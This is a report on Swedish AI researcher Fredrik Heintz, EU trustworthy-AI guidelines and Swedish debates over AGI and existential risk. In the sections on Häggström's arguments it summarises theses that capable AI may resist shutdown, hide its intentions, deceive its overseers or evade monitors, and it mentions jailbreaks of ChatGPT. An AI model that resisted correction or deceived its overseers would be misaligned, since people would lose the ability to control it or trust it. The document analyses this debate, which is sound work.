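# Fredrik Heintz on AI risk, AGI and catastrophic-risk debates

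## Heintz's background and the European idea of trustworthy AI, 2018 to 2022

Fredrik Heintz is a Swedish computer scientist and professor at Linköping University. He studies how to build AI systems that people have good reason to trust, and he has advised the Swedish government and the European Union on AI policy. Since 2023, much of the public argument about AI has been about whether it could destroy humanity. Heintz came to that argument from a field concerned with other problems, such as preventing drone crashes and ensuring that people can check and contest automated decisions.

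Three terms recur in this report. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual tasks, though definitions vary. An existential risk is a risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. Trustworthy AI is an EU expert group's term for AI that is lawful, ethical and robust. The group, which included Heintz, spelled out what this means in seven requirements.

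### Research and posts

Heintz received his doctorate from Linköping University in 2009 and became a full professor in September 2021, according to the university's page *Fredrik Heintz*. He works on autonomous systems, such as drones that act without a person steering each move. He also works on stream reasoning, which means drawing logical conclusions from data that keeps arriving, for instance from a sensor. He is also interested in the overlap between machine learning and knowledge representation, which means writing facts and rules in a form a computer can reason with.

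He has spent much of his career running research programmes. He has belonged to WASP, a large Swedish programme for AI and autonomous systems, since it began in 2015. He directed its graduate school until 2025 and has co-directed the programme since January 2025. From 2020 to 2024 he coordinated TAILOR, a European research network, and since 2023 he has coordinated TrustLLM, an EU project that trains language models from scratch. He is a former president of the Swedish AI Society.

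His policy work began with the EU's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, which the European Commission set up in June 2018. He later joined the Swedish government's AI Commission and became a senior adviser to the International AI Safety Report. In 2026 he joined the EU's Scientific Panel on AI and became director of RESIST, a Swedish centre for cyber-resilient AI.

### The 2019 guidelines

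The expert group had 52 members. According to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), the group published a draft in December 2018, received more than 500 comments, and presented the final text on 8 April 2019. The guidelines are not legally binding.

The guidelines begin with three components of trustworthy AI: it should obey the law, respect ethical principles, and be robust, both technically and in its social setting. The ethical component rests on four principles, which Heintz (2022), in the slides *Hybrid AI for Trustworthy AI*, lists as respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability (openness about what a system can do and why it decides as it does). The group dropped a fifth principle, "do good", which had been in the draft. It then derived seven more concrete requirements from the principles.

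| Requirement | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | People can make informed decisions, and can supervise the system |
| Technical robustness and safety | Security, accuracy, reproducible results, a fallback plan for failures |
| Privacy and data governance | Protection of personal data, control over data quality and access |
| Transparency | Traceable decisions, explanations suited to the listener, notice that one is dealing with an AI |
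| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | No unfair bias, access for people with disabilities |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Benefit for all people, including future generations, and care for the environment |
| Accountability | Audits, clear responsibility, redress for those harmed |

In July 2020 the group turned the requirements into the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, a checklist that developers can use to assess their own systems.

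For a drone that searches a forest for a missing hiker, human oversight means that an operator can follow the flight and take the controls, and that somebody with authority decides whether to send the drone up at all. To meet the robustness requirement, the builders need to plan whether the drone will hover, fly home or land if it loses its radio link. They also need to know how often its software misses people in the camera images. Accountability requires a flight log from which an investigator could work out why the drone crossed a road at low height. That log may contain footage of bystanders, which privacy rules would require the builders to delete. The 2018 draft covered such conflicts and directed developers to document the trade-offs they make.

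### What the experts wrote about AGI

The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) had a passage on "potential longer-term concerns". Its examples were artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents (systems that make their own moral judgments and act on them), and AGI that improves itself without supervision. The group called these scenarios speculative. It wrote that their probability might be very low as seen at the time, but the harm could in some cases be very high, so it made sense to invest in reducing the uncertainty.

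The reasoning about AGI, given in a footnote, was that if one generation of AGI builds a more powerful one, nothing guarantees that the new one will keep the same goals. It might "lose alignment with human values" even if the original designers had implemented those values carefully. This did not apply to the AI systems of the time, according to the same footnote.

The group said its members had not agreed on how much concern any item in the wider chapter deserved. The chapter also covered facial recognition, citizen scoring and autonomous weapons, but the group called only the longer-term passage "highly controversial".

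Little of the passage on long-term risks survived in the final guidelines. In *No red lines*, Chris Klöver and Alexander Fanta reconstructed the negotiations from interviews with members. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, had argued for the passage, although he too thought the scenarios very unlikely. The AI ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi had threatened to leave the group if it stayed in. The final guidelines keep a short paragraph on longer-term concerns, so Klöver and Fanta slightly overstate the cut when they write that the section disappeared completely. Superintelligence and related ideas were moved to a footnote, which says that some members saw them as possible long-term risks and many others thought this unrealistic.

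Metzinger blamed industry for weakening the guidelines. The journalists Klöver and Fanta counted 26 of the 52 members as representatives of companies or their lobby associations, and they describe how industry members got the term "red lines" removed from the text. Industry influence explains the dispute over the AGI passage less well. The two people named as the passage's fiercest opponents were academics (though Floridi had been in line to advise Google on ethics), and they seem to have really disagreed with Metzinger about what deserves attention. In newspaper remarks that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary* reproduces, Metzinger said the guidelines "ignore long-term risks" but also called them the best in the world on their subject.

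Heintz has made no known public statement about this dispute. His membership of the group is a poor guide to his view, because the draft carried a notice that it did not prejudice any individual member's position. The group also included both Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, and people who thought such risks were a distraction.

### TAILOR and the case for combining methods

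The guidelines set goals for developers but left much of how to meet them to research. TAILOR was one of six networks that the EU set up to strengthen its AI research, with 54 partners in 20 countries and about €12 million in funding. It was founded on the premise that trustworthy AI needs learning, optimisation and reasoning together, according to Sapienza University of Rome's *Tailor* page.

Learning, reasoning and optimisation each have a different weakness. A learning system picks up patterns from examples and copes well with noisy camera images, but what it has learned is stored as a mass of numbers that nobody can read as rules. A reasoning system derives conclusions from explicit statements, so a person can check every step, but somebody has to supply those statements because a camera does not produce them. Optimisation finds the best option by a given measure, so the result is only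 as good as that measure. The hope was that adding an explicit layer of logic to a learned model would make the whole system easier to verify and explain.

Heintz's own group has a working example, which he presented in his 2022 slides. It starts with a model that learns from recorded flight paths, using Gaussian processes, a statistical method that gives both a prediction and a margin of error. The model estimates where the drone is, where it will be shortly, and how sure it can be of either. Next comes a safety rule written in temporal logic, a formal language with words such as "always" and "eventually". A simple rule would be:

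always (altitude > 3)

But a drone never knows its altitude exactly. Heintz and his doctoral student Mattias Tiger therefore put the uncertainty inside the rule:

always ( Pr(altitude₂|₀ > 3) ≥ 0.99 )

The first subscript is the time the estimate is about, and the second is the time at which the software makes it. The formula means that the probability of the drone being above 3 metres two time steps from now must be at least 99%, given the information it has now.

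Suppose the estimated height is 3.4 metres with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the errors follow a bell curve, the drone is almost certainly above 3 metres now. The model predicts the same height two steps ahead, but in gusty wind the standard deviation grows to 0.3. The probability that the drone will be above 3 metres then drops to about 91%, the rule fails, and the monitor can raise an alarm before the drone has sunk.

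The software also compares earlier predictions with what then happened, a check that Heintz calls introspective. If the drone keeps straying outside the predicted band, perhaps because of a damaged rotor, the learned model no longer describes the drone and the planner should stop relying on it.

This helps anyone who has to approve such a drone, because an inspector can read the rule without understanding the learned model, and each alarm can be traced to a particular rule at a particular moment. But the 99% guarantee is only as reliable as the model's own estimate of its uncertainty, which is why the introspective check matters.

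It was much less clear how far the approach extended beyond drones. In a description of its work on combining neural networks with logic, TAILOR acknowledged that existing hybrids were severely limited in their reasoning and explanation. Researchers had either built the logic into the network or used it only to guide training, and the results did not yet support realistic applications. The premise was therefore still unproven for large neural networks. TAILOR's *Strategic Research and Innovation Roadmap* did include a chapter on foundation models, the broadly trained models behind today's chatbots.

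### Why Heintz thought the work mattered

On 30 September 2022, two months before the release of ChatGPT, Heintz told Linköping University (2022) that AI was "in its infancy" and that in fifty years people would find the AI work of 2022 "pretty primitive". He wanted to lay the foundations of trustworthy AI immediately because he thought most of the field remained to be discovered.

He expected the ethical part to be the hardest. He asked whether justice means giving everyone an equal share or giving each person what they need to reach the same level. Philosophers had argued over this for centuries, and he did not expect a quick answer from computer scientists. He also complained that lawyers wrote many of the EU's legal proposals without knowing enough about AI. "Legislation and standards must be based on knowledge," he said, adding that researchers could supply it. He thought that benefit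 to society mattered most in the end, and that AI had to be centred on people to achieve it.

He reaches a similar conclusion in his slides from that November. Near the end, he quotes the chess champion Garry Kasparov's observation that a weak player with a machine and a good process beat a strong computer on its own. Heintz mentions neither AGI nor extinction in the interview or the slides. His case for starting early resembles safety researchers' argument that the groundwork has to exist before powerful systems do, but he tied it to social benefit and sound law rather than catastrophe.

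### Do these methods reach a system with the wrong goals?

The obvious objection to treating trustworthy AI as an answer to existential risk is that a system could pass a fairness audit, protect everyone's data and still pursue a goal its makers never intended. Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, explains the reasoning in detail. He is not neutral. In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), he says that he helped Metzinger with passages that were left out of the final guidelines.

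In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) starts from the claim that machines far better than people at the skills needed to take power are possible, perhaps soon. He adds two theses. The first is that almost any final goal can go with any level of intelligence, so a very capable system need not care about human welfare. The second is that almost any final goal gives a system reason to avoid being switched off, to gather resources, and to hide its intentions while it is weaker than the people watching it. Häggström grants that none of this is as certain as a mathematical theorem. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon have replied that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out that killing people for a trivial goal is wrong. Häggström answers that it might well understand human values without sharing them. His answer seems right, but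 it shows only that such a system is possible, not how likely anyone is to build one.

If the worry is sound, the seven requirements differ greatly in how well they address it. Fairness and privacy govern how a system treats people while it does its assigned job, but hardly address whether it is doing that job. Societal well-being nominally covers extinction, since it mentions future generations, but it includes nothing an engineer can measure.

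Human oversight carries over most directly, because people who can watch a system and stop it have some protection whatever its goals are. But the guidelines assume a system that lets itself be stopped, and Häggström's second thesis is a reason to doubt that assumption. Oversight was also not among the main research themes of Heintz's network. CORDIS's *Paving the way for AI we can trust* lists the six dimensions of trustworthy AI in TAILOR's handbook as explainability, safety, fairness, accountability, privacy and sustainability.

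Robustness and safety carry over too, as researchers on existential risk said at the time. In *Response to the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence*, a comment on the 2018 draft, Shahar Avin and Haydn Belfield singled out these two as particularly important, since nobody would call an unreliable or unsafe bridge trustworthy. They proposed additions such as formal verification, a mathematical proof that software behaves as intended, and red teaming, in which experts attack a system to find its weak points. Both would be useful against a dangerous AI. But robustness can also increase the danger, because a system that reliably pursues a bad goal is worse than one that breaks down. Metzinger made a similar point about people, arguing that robust AI makes an unscrupulous government's misconduct more effective.

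Transparency and accountability fall somewhere in between. An explanation written for a rejected loan applicant reveals little about a system's ultimate goals, and a deceptive system could produce a pleasing explanation. Tools that let outsiders inspect the system itself would be far more useful. Audits help for the same reason, but redress after a catastrophe is possible only if people survive to claim it.

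Heintz's drone monitor would raise the same alarm whether the drone was descending because of a gust, a software bug or a hostile plan. This is a strength for any harm that engineers can describe in terms of things they can measure. But nobody knows how to write "does not deceive its operators" as a formula about altitude and time, and a system that behaved well until it was powerful enough to misbehave would pass every comparison between prediction and outcome until then. Alignment research, the effort to give AI the goals its makers intend, tries to solve these problems. In *How humanity could survive the AI crisis* (2026), Häggström judged that this research still lagged far behind the growth in what AI can do.

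## ChatGPT, the pause letter and the extinction statement, 2023

On 17 March 2023, less than four months after the release of ChatGPT, Linköping University published an interview in which Heintz called the chatbot a small step for research but a giant leap for utility. The university introduced the interview by asking whether the new technology was a threat or an opportunity, according to *News & Publications*, a page run by his research group, the Reasoning and Learning Lab. His remark is about ChatGPT's scientific novelty and usefulness. It doesn't settle how dangerous the chatbot is, because a product can do a lot of harm without containing much new science.

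On the same day, Linköping University (2023) quoted him on students using ChatGPT to write their essays, a practice teachers had almost no way of detecting. He described ChatGPT as "a tool that can write text", compared its arrival to that of the calculator in mathematics, and hoped it would lead to more interesting tasks.

Heintz came closer to the wider debate in a talk at his department's 40th anniversary conference that year. In Beckman's (2023) report for the university, Heintz calls AI a general purpose technology, one that affects a whole economy and many other technologies, much as electricity did. He said this made AI "much harder to manage" because nobody could put it in a box or hand it to one division. He was talking about how organisations work, though out of context the remark could sound like a warning about losing control of AI.

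Heintz also addressed the worry that AI will outcompete humans in different fields. He thought it more likely that people and organisations that use AI well would outcompete those that do not. This answers a worry about jobs and competitiveness, but it assumes that a person with an AI will keep doing better than the AI alone, which people worried about AGI doubt. He expected the biggest scientific breakthroughs to come in other sciences that use AI, and ended with Europe's progress towards reliable AI that complies with the law.

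### The two appeals

Five days after the March interview, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which became known as the pause letter. Its signatories asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted a pause that outsiders could verify and that included all the key developers. They also said governments should impose a pause if the labs did not agree to one quickly.

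The signatories argued that labs were racing to build systems that nobody could "understand, predict, or reliably control". They asked whether people should automate away fulfilling jobs, develop minds that might eventually replace humans, or let machines flood the media with propaganda. During the pause, labs and independent experts were to write shared safety rules that would make systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", and outside auditors were to check compliance. They also called for new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, liability for harm caused by AI, and public money for safety research.

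Most of this did not depend on a pause. The signatories exempted AI development in general, and they wanted research to concentrate on making existing systems more accurate, transparent, robust and trustworthy. Heintz's field had been working on that for years, so its researchers could have supported much of the letter while rejecting its main demand. That demand was also vague, because the signatories gave no measure of "more powerful than GPT-4", and a lab would have needed one before it started training.

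The letter had 27,565 signatures by 5 May, and the Future of Life Institute later listed 31,810. It drew a lot of attention, but The Decoder, a technology news site, concluded in hindsight that it had no effect on the industry's pace.

The extinction statement followed on 30 May. Its single sentence calls for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, the organisers kept it short because people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks. It contains no probability, deadline or policy, which helps explain how the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic could sign it while their companies kept building more powerful systems.

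The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) went further than the statement, putting the risk of extinction from AI "on scale with nuclear war". The signatories had agreed only that both deserved priority. The press release also called it crucial to address the harm AI was already doing.

Heintz made no known public comment on either appeal in 2023, and neither organisation lists him among its prominent signatories. In November that year the university announced TrustLLM, a new project he coordinates, as an effort to build a reliable, open and sustainable ChatGPT for European languages. The pause would have applied to TrustLLM only if its models had been more powerful than GPT-4.

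### The dispute in Sweden

Swedes were prominent on both sides. Max Tegmark, the Swedish American physicist and president of the Future of Life Institute, led the campaign for a pause. Olle Häggström also signed the letter, and said in *AI*, an article in the University of Gothenburg's magazine GU Journal, that he had not hesitated. But he thought a pause was far too little, and wanted an international agreement banning this type of research indefinitely, with rules as strict as those against the spread of nuclear weapons. He thought AGI might be 20 or 30 years away, but would most likely arrive within a decade or even the next year.

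The Swedish dispute over AI risk predated the pause letter. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén et al., 2024), a study of Swedish opinion pieces, mentions an article of 18 February 2023 in the newspaper *Göteborgs-Posten* whose author accused leading AI companies of playing Russian roulette. Six days later the same newspaper printed a piece whose title translates as "Scaremongering about AI hides the real problems". One of its authors was Moa Johansson, an AI researcher at Chalmers, who also co-wrote the study.

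Sara Mazur, chair of WASP, the research programme in which Heintz had a leading role, was polite about the letter but doubted that a pause was possible. In *Open AI research the only way forward*, an interview with the Royal Swedish Academy of Engineering Sciences (IVA), she argued that the signatories' concerns were a reason to do more research. Politicians need knowledge to write good laws, she said, and open research provides it. WASP was then helping to train GPT-SW3, a language model for the Nordic languages. Mazur did not expect a pause to affect it, because the work was academic, open and not aimed at a commercial product.

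Her point about knowledge resembles Heintz's complaint in 2022 that people who knew too little about AI were writing the laws on it. Her defence of GPT-SW3 is weaker. The pause proposed in the letter depended on how powerful a system was, so an academic purpose would not have exempted a model more powerful than GPT-4. She also warned against preventing harmless research that could save lives, but the proposed pause would not have affected most research.

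Six researchers, not including Heintz, wrote the response from WASP-HS, WASP's sister programme for the humanities and social sciences. In *Why We Shouldn’t Pause Research on AI*, Dignum, Balkenius and colleagues (2023) called for stronger governance and steady funding of transparent research across disciplines. They wanted to deal with the actual effects of AI "rather than causing alarm about theoretical risks" from superintelligence or AGI. The lead author, Virginia Dignum, had taken a consistent position in the EU expert group, where she opposed the passage on long-term risks.

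Mazur and the WASP-HS group both recommended more of the kind of research that their programmes pay for. This is a reason for some caution, though not for dismissing them, since the pause letter also asked for research money. Häggström and Johansson also agreed that legislation was needed, but they disagreed about how much time there was and which dangers the laws should deal with first.

### Present harms against long-term risks

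Johansson disagreed with Häggström partly on technical grounds. She told GU Journal that ChatGPT calculates probabilities and works well because it learned from enormous amounts of text and from people who rated its answers. She considered it nowhere near general intelligence and saw no guarantee that a larger network would develop superintelligence. The technology was already helping scammers, spammers and political campaigners produce convincing messages for particular audiences, and it used a great deal of energy.

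Others suspected a commercial motive. Adam Wickberg argued in KTH's *The threat of a hostile AI turns into a PR stunt* (2023) that only the technology companies profit from the image of a dangerous superintelligence. A company might like people to think its product is that powerful, but a warning can be true even if a company profits from it. A commercial motive also doesn't fit the pause letter well, since the companies would have had to stop their most advanced work.

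Häggström replied to the wider complaint in his 2024 essay on AI ethics and AI safety, asking whether attention to one takes attention from the other. By AI ethics he means work on problems such as bias, privacy and misinformation, and by AI safety mainly work on existential risk. One does take attention from the other if the total is fixed, but concern about extinction may also make people take AI's effects more seriously in general. Suppose a newspaper runs ten articles a month on AI risks, three of them about extinction. If interest doubles the total to twenty, with eight about extinction, the number about other harms still rises from seven to twelve.

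Häggström cites two early attempts to find out whether talk of extinction draws attention away from AI ethics or adds to it. Grunewald looked at several indicators of attention and funding for AI ethics after the two appeals of 2023, and they pointed to a substantial increase over the rest of the year. The appeals may not have been the cause, since so much else happened in AI that year. Friedrich ran an experiment and found that people who had first encountered AI safety concerns were more willing to support action on AI ethics. Häggström does not treat either result as conclusive, but they put the burden of proof on those who are certain that talk of extinction crowds out everything else.

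He also objects to the word "long-term". In 2020 the most ambitious forecast of transformative AI, by Ajeya Cotra, had a median about three decades away. By 2024 many estimates had fallen below ten years. Someone who expects a catastrophe within the decade is not asking people to neglect the present for the sake of distant generations, which is why Häggström had stopped emphasising future generations in public debate.

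He defends the possibility of superintelligence by pointing out that evolution produced human intelligence by crude local search and is unlikely to have found the best possible design. He also answers the objection that a language model can only write text, arguing that a system that is good at deception can get people to act for it and so does not need a robot body. His answer is relevant to any description of ChatGPT as a text-writing tool, including Heintz's, though Heintz was discussing exams and drew no conclusion about catastrophe from that description.

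Häggström doesn't fully answer Johansson's technical objection. He can show that machines smarter than people are possible, but this doesn't show that larger language models will lead to them. He is more convincing when he says that uncertainty about the date is no reason to assume it is far off. Even if he is right about the danger, a pause might not work, and he does little to answer Mazur's doubt that anyone could enforce one. He is least convincing when he suggests psychological reasons why AI ethicists dismiss existential risk, such as a habit of joking about science fiction. He admits that this is speculation, and it doesn't answer an argument like Johansson's.

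Häggström ends by urging the two camps to unite. He borrows an argument from the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote that soon after ChatGPT's release, users tricked it into giving drug recipes and racist slurs, which OpenAI had tried to prevent. People who want less racist AI and people who fear being killed by AI therefore share the problem that developers cannot reliably control what they build. Häggström sees the accelerationists, who fear that regulation will hold back AI's benefits, as the two camps' common opponents. The accelerationists had supporters in Sweden too. In *Why the Swedes are losing the AI debate*, Olsson (2023) thought that the American investor Marc Andreessen was beating Tegmark in the argument, but admitted to a bias towards optimism.

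### What the opinion pages contained

Bruinsma and colleagues measured how common each kind of argument was. They searched a Swedish media archive for opinion pieces published between January 2000 and 25 October 2023 that mentioned AI, found 318, and kept the 74 that were really about AI. Three academics, from economics, computer science and political science, divided these among themselves and read them without the authors' names.

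The coders counted a piece as being about risk only if risk was part of its main argument. They labelled a risk "short-term" if it was a concrete, present problem, and "long-term" if it was a hypothetical scenario or a threat to humanity's existence. They classed 31 pieces as short-term and 11 as long-term, and found no central argument about risk in the other 32. Both kinds of warning became more frequent after the release of ChatGPT, but short-term warnings increased more. This suggests that talk of extinction had not pushed present harms out of the Swedish debate.

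Academics wrote 31 of the 74 pieces, including 8 of the 11 on long-term risk. The study also breaks down the academic authors by discipline. The table shows every discipline with at least five entries, along with neuroscience:

| Discipline | Long-term risk | Short-term risk | No risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 0 | 13 | 2 |
| Social science | 0 | 8 | 1 |
| Economics | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Business administration | 0 | 3 | 2 |
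| Mathematics | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Philosophy | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Neuroscience | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The full breakdown has 53 entries, more than the number of pieces by academics, presumably because a joint article counts once for each author. The 13 short-term entries for computer scientists may therefore come from far fewer articles. With numbers this small, a few prolific writers can determine the result for a whole discipline. One person wrote all four of the long-term pieces from mathematics.

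The "long-term" label also mixes how soon a danger might arrive with how speculative it seems, which is the confusion Häggström complains of. The Russian roulette article argued that ChatGPT was only a small step from AGI, yet the coders classed it as long-term. Johansson had co-written two of the 74 pieces, which the study discloses, and another coder handled both.

Bruinsma and colleagues infer that Swedish computer scientists do not want to focus on long-term risk. Their figures cover what these researchers published in newspapers, which may differ from what they believed. Some may have thought the danger was negligible, while others may have preferred to write about systems they knew. Either way, Heintz's silence on extinction in 2023 was not unusual for a computer scientist in Sweden.

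## The Swedish AI Commission on existential risk, 2024 and 2025

In December 2023 Heintz joined the Swedish government's AI Commission, which later published an opinion on existential risk. The government had set up the commission to propose how Sweden could develop and use more AI sustainably and safely. Carl-Henric Svanberg, chairman of the truck maker Volvo, led it. The ten other members included WASP chair Sara Mazur, editor-in-chief Mathias Sundin and an information security specialist.

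Heintz told Linköping University (2023) that he hoped to contribute technical expertise and his experience of working on AI in the EU. He said that a chain is no stronger than its weakest link, so he wanted to improve society's understanding of AI and have universities teach relevant AI skills in all their courses. He spoke of challenges and opportunities but did not mention catastrophe.

The commission had until July 2025, but it delivered its roadmap of 75 proposals on 26 November 2024 because its members thought the political decisions were urgent. In February 2025 it completed its work with a formal report on the proposals' costs and consequences (AI-kommissionen, 2025).

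### The risks in the roadmap

The AI Commission (2024) worried most about Sweden falling behind. The country had dropped in a year from 17th to 25th place in one international index, and the members called a passive approach "the worst and most risky option".

They also wrote a chapter on security, warning that hostile states were already using AI and that disinformation was one of its most obvious uses. Criminals used AI for fraud, they wrote, and it could help a lone terrorist plan an attack. They called the risks of weapons that kill without a human decision obvious, and regretted that international law did not clearly regulate such weapons. They also warned that even without an attacker, an automated security system might react too quickly and escalate a conflict before anyone understood what was happening.

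The commission's members were also concerned about dependence on technology. Three American companies controlled two-thirds of the European cloud market. The members warned that an organisation that relies on AI may be unable to return to manual work when the system fails, because the workload will have grown too large. They wanted contingency plans for such failures, and AI scenarios in national security exercises.

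The chapter ends with a two-paragraph box on existential risk. The members accepted that AGI might arrive, "according to some perhaps already within the next few years", but did not think it would necessarily be dangerous. They summarised the worry as AI systems developing a will of their own, seeing people as a threat and becoming too capable for anyone to stop. They mentioned the pause letter and the objection that malicious actors would ignore a pause. They concluded that concerns about existential risk had to be taken into account, but regretted that parts of the public debate had focused on "speculative risks with very low probability".

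The commission proposed a Swedish institute for AI security to help separate real risks from imagined ones. (Swedish has one word, *säkerhet*, for both safety and security.) The institute would be an independent authority that does its own research, publishes an annual report on the most important risks and works with similar institutes abroad. It would be able to host a laboratory for testing AI. If its research showed that a risk was imaginary or exaggerated, it would have to say so. The commission wanted SEK 30 million a year for the institute and a research fund of SEK 50 million. By comparison, it asked for SEK 300 million a year for new centres of excellence in AI research.

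### Heintz's part in the text

Heintz signed both the roadmap and the final report. Members of a Swedish government committee can attach reservations to its report, and the final report's table of contents lists none, so he accepted the passage on existential risk enough to sign it. But eleven members and seven high-level experts signed the roadmap, and a signature on a joint report does not show who wrote a given sentence or how strongly each person agreed with it.

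Sundin has written that Heintz did extra work on the chapter "AI for all". That chapter covers skills, innovation and the public sector, which fits the hopes Heintz expressed in 2023. Security is covered in a separate chapter. Sundin has also used the phrase "bad science fiction", but nothing shows that Heintz shares the sentiment.

### How low is "very low"?

The commission gave no evidence that the probability was low. The box contains no estimate, survey or technical argument, and its only footnote refers to the pause letter, whose signatories thought the danger serious. The members could have cited sceptics such as Moa Johansson, but did not.

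They also chose a weak version of the worry. Olle Häggström's argument about goals does not require AI to be hostile or to have a will in any human sense. In *AI är mänsklighetens största ödesfråga* (AI is humanity's most fateful question), a talk given in Lund in May 2025, Häggström (2025) describes another route that needs no hostile machine. In this scenario, which researchers call gradual disempowerment, competition pushes companies and authorities to remove people from one decision after another, until people no longer have any real influence over society. The commission had described an early stage of this when it warned that organisations might be unable to go back to working without AI, but it treated this as a problem of power cuts and broken servers.

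The commission's call for evidence is reasonable, but there are no past cases from which to estimate how often AI causes extinction. Researchers can instead divide the scenario into steps and look for evidence on each. Suppose someone puts the chance of AGI within twenty years at 50%, the chance that it then has dangerous goals at 10%, and the chance that people fail to stop it at 20%. The product is 1%. Someone who puts the last two figures at 30% and 50% gets 7.5%. The calculation shows where the two people disagree, though neither result is a measurement. Experiments can test whether models pursue goals their developers did not intend, and red teams can test whether a model can evade the people and software supervising it.

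Trends in capability are also measurable. In the Lund talk Häggström cites a March 2025 study by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The study measured the length of tasks AI could complete, based on how long they take a human expert. This had grown from a few seconds in 2019 to about an hour, doubling every seven months on average. At that rate it would reach eight hours by December 2026, and by then AI models did often finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day. A correct forecast about programming makes short timelines harder to dismiss as speculation, though it does not show that AI will take over the world.

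The METR study came out after the roadmap, so the commission could not have used it. But it could have used the testimony that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, gave at a US Senate hearing in September 2024. She said that many people inside the leading companies expected AI as capable as humans to be extremely disruptive at the least, and at worst to cause literal human extinction. Her testimony is evidence of what insiders believed rather than of how likely extinction is, since people who expect AI to be enormously powerful are more likely to work at these companies. The commission still had a reason to explain why it thought otherwise.

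Even a low probability might be too high. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who offers to save five minutes by jumping an opening bridge, with a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car, including the passenger's family. No sane passenger would agree. The comparison is somewhat unfair because AI could bring much larger benefits, including life-saving medical treatments, but it shows why "very low" needs a number. The commission would be right to complain about the attention the risk receives if the probability were one in a billion, but badly wrong if it were one in a hundred.

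The commission asked for less evidence when it discussed benefits. Svanberg wrote in the foreword that Sweden could not wait for complete knowledge before acting, and the members praised earlier Swedish investments made "often on an uncertain evidence base". They could have applied the same reasoning to precautions, as the EU expert group did in 2018 when it thought reducing the uncertainty was worth some investment. The proposed institute could have worked on reducing that uncertainty, although the commission had already suggested what answer it expected.

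The commission's complaint about the public debate is also a doubtful description of Swedish newspapers. In the study of opinion pieces up to October 2023, warnings about present problems were almost three times as common as warnings about long-term ones. The commission may have been thinking of television, social media or the international debate, but it gave no examples.

Critics of the roadmap focused on other matters. The Young Academy of Sweden, an organisation of younger researchers, objected to detailed political control of research and wanted academics in the key posts, partly because academics understand AI's risks. Örebro University asked the government not to concentrate everything in the big cities. Häggström argues the opposing case on existential risk in his Lund talk, but he mentions neither the commission nor Heintz, and neither is known to have replied.

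### Heintz's own statements in 2024 and 2025

Heintz's slides from these years give a better idea of his own concerns. In April 2024, while the commission was at work, *Towards Trustworthy AI* (Heintz, 2024) listed safety, explainability, fairness and governance as research problems that were "still mostly unsolved". He thought solving them would most likely require combining learning from data with explicit reasoning, the idea behind TAILOR.

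On one slide, Heintz answered the question "Can you Trust ChatGPT?" with "No!" His reasons were that OpenAI revealed very little about the training data, and that the chatbot confidently made things up, gave false references and could not count or draw logical conclusions. He added that it was still useful. His point about logic no longer holds for later models. Most of his reasons concern unreliability, whereas people who fear extinction worry about a system that is very good at pursuing the wrong goal. Progress in AI can make systems more reliable while making the pursuit of a wrong goal more dangerous.

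In the same slides he cited a Harvard Business School working paper by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, in which knowledge workers using AI finished 12% more tasks, worked 25% faster and produced work that was 40% higher in quality. This supports his view that people who use AI well will do better than those who don't. In his Lund talk, Häggström warned that this advantage may not last. Heintz had quoted Kasparov in 2022 on the strength of a chess player working with a machine, but by the end of the 2010s the human could add almost nothing. Häggström also cited a study in *Nature* in which doctors using an AI system made less accurate diagnoses than the system did alone, though only in a narrow, text-based test.

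Heintz came closest to the vocabulary of AI safety in his October 2024 slides, *TrustLLM* (Heintz, 2024), where he quotes a definition of alignment under which a misaligned system "pursues unintended objectives". That definition is broad enough to cover both a chatbot that ignores an instruction and a superintelligence that disregards human interests. The slides cover only ordinary language models and don't mention AGI or extinction.

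When TrustLLM began, Heintz told Linköping University (2023) that Europe had to "lead through innovation, not only through regulation." He later travelled to Brasília and São Paulo to meet legislators and experts working on Brazil's AI law. An undated article on the Brazilian news site O Mundo Diplomático, apparently from 2025, reported that he would present the EU's harmonised rules and the Swedish roadmap. Heintz said he was focused on presenting the roadmap and finding partners, so he was willing to promote the commission's work as a whole. The article includes no comments from him about existential risk.

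In August 2025 Heintz opened a seminar on ethics and trust in language models. According to Linköping University (2025), he named privacy, copyright, factual accuracy, openness and geopolitics as the central ethical challenges, and said, "Perfect is the enemy of good." This is sensible advice for the models he was discussing, whose mistakes developers can find and correct in the next version, but it would be poor advice for a system whose first serious failure nobody could undo.

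### TrustLLM

Heintz worked on the risks he did name through TrustLLM, a three-year project that began in November 2023 with about SEK 70 million in funding and eleven partners in six countries. Its researchers set out to train an open language model for the Germanic languages. Asked what success would look like, Heintz said in NTNU's *TrustLLM* that he would be happy with a reference model that attracted attention around the world.

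The researchers collected text in languages from German to Faroese, removed duplicates and low-quality text, and tried to protect personal data and copyright. They then trained a model to predict text. Such a model can write fluently but does not reliably follow instructions, so developers next train it on examples of good answers and adjust it using feedback on which answers people prefer.

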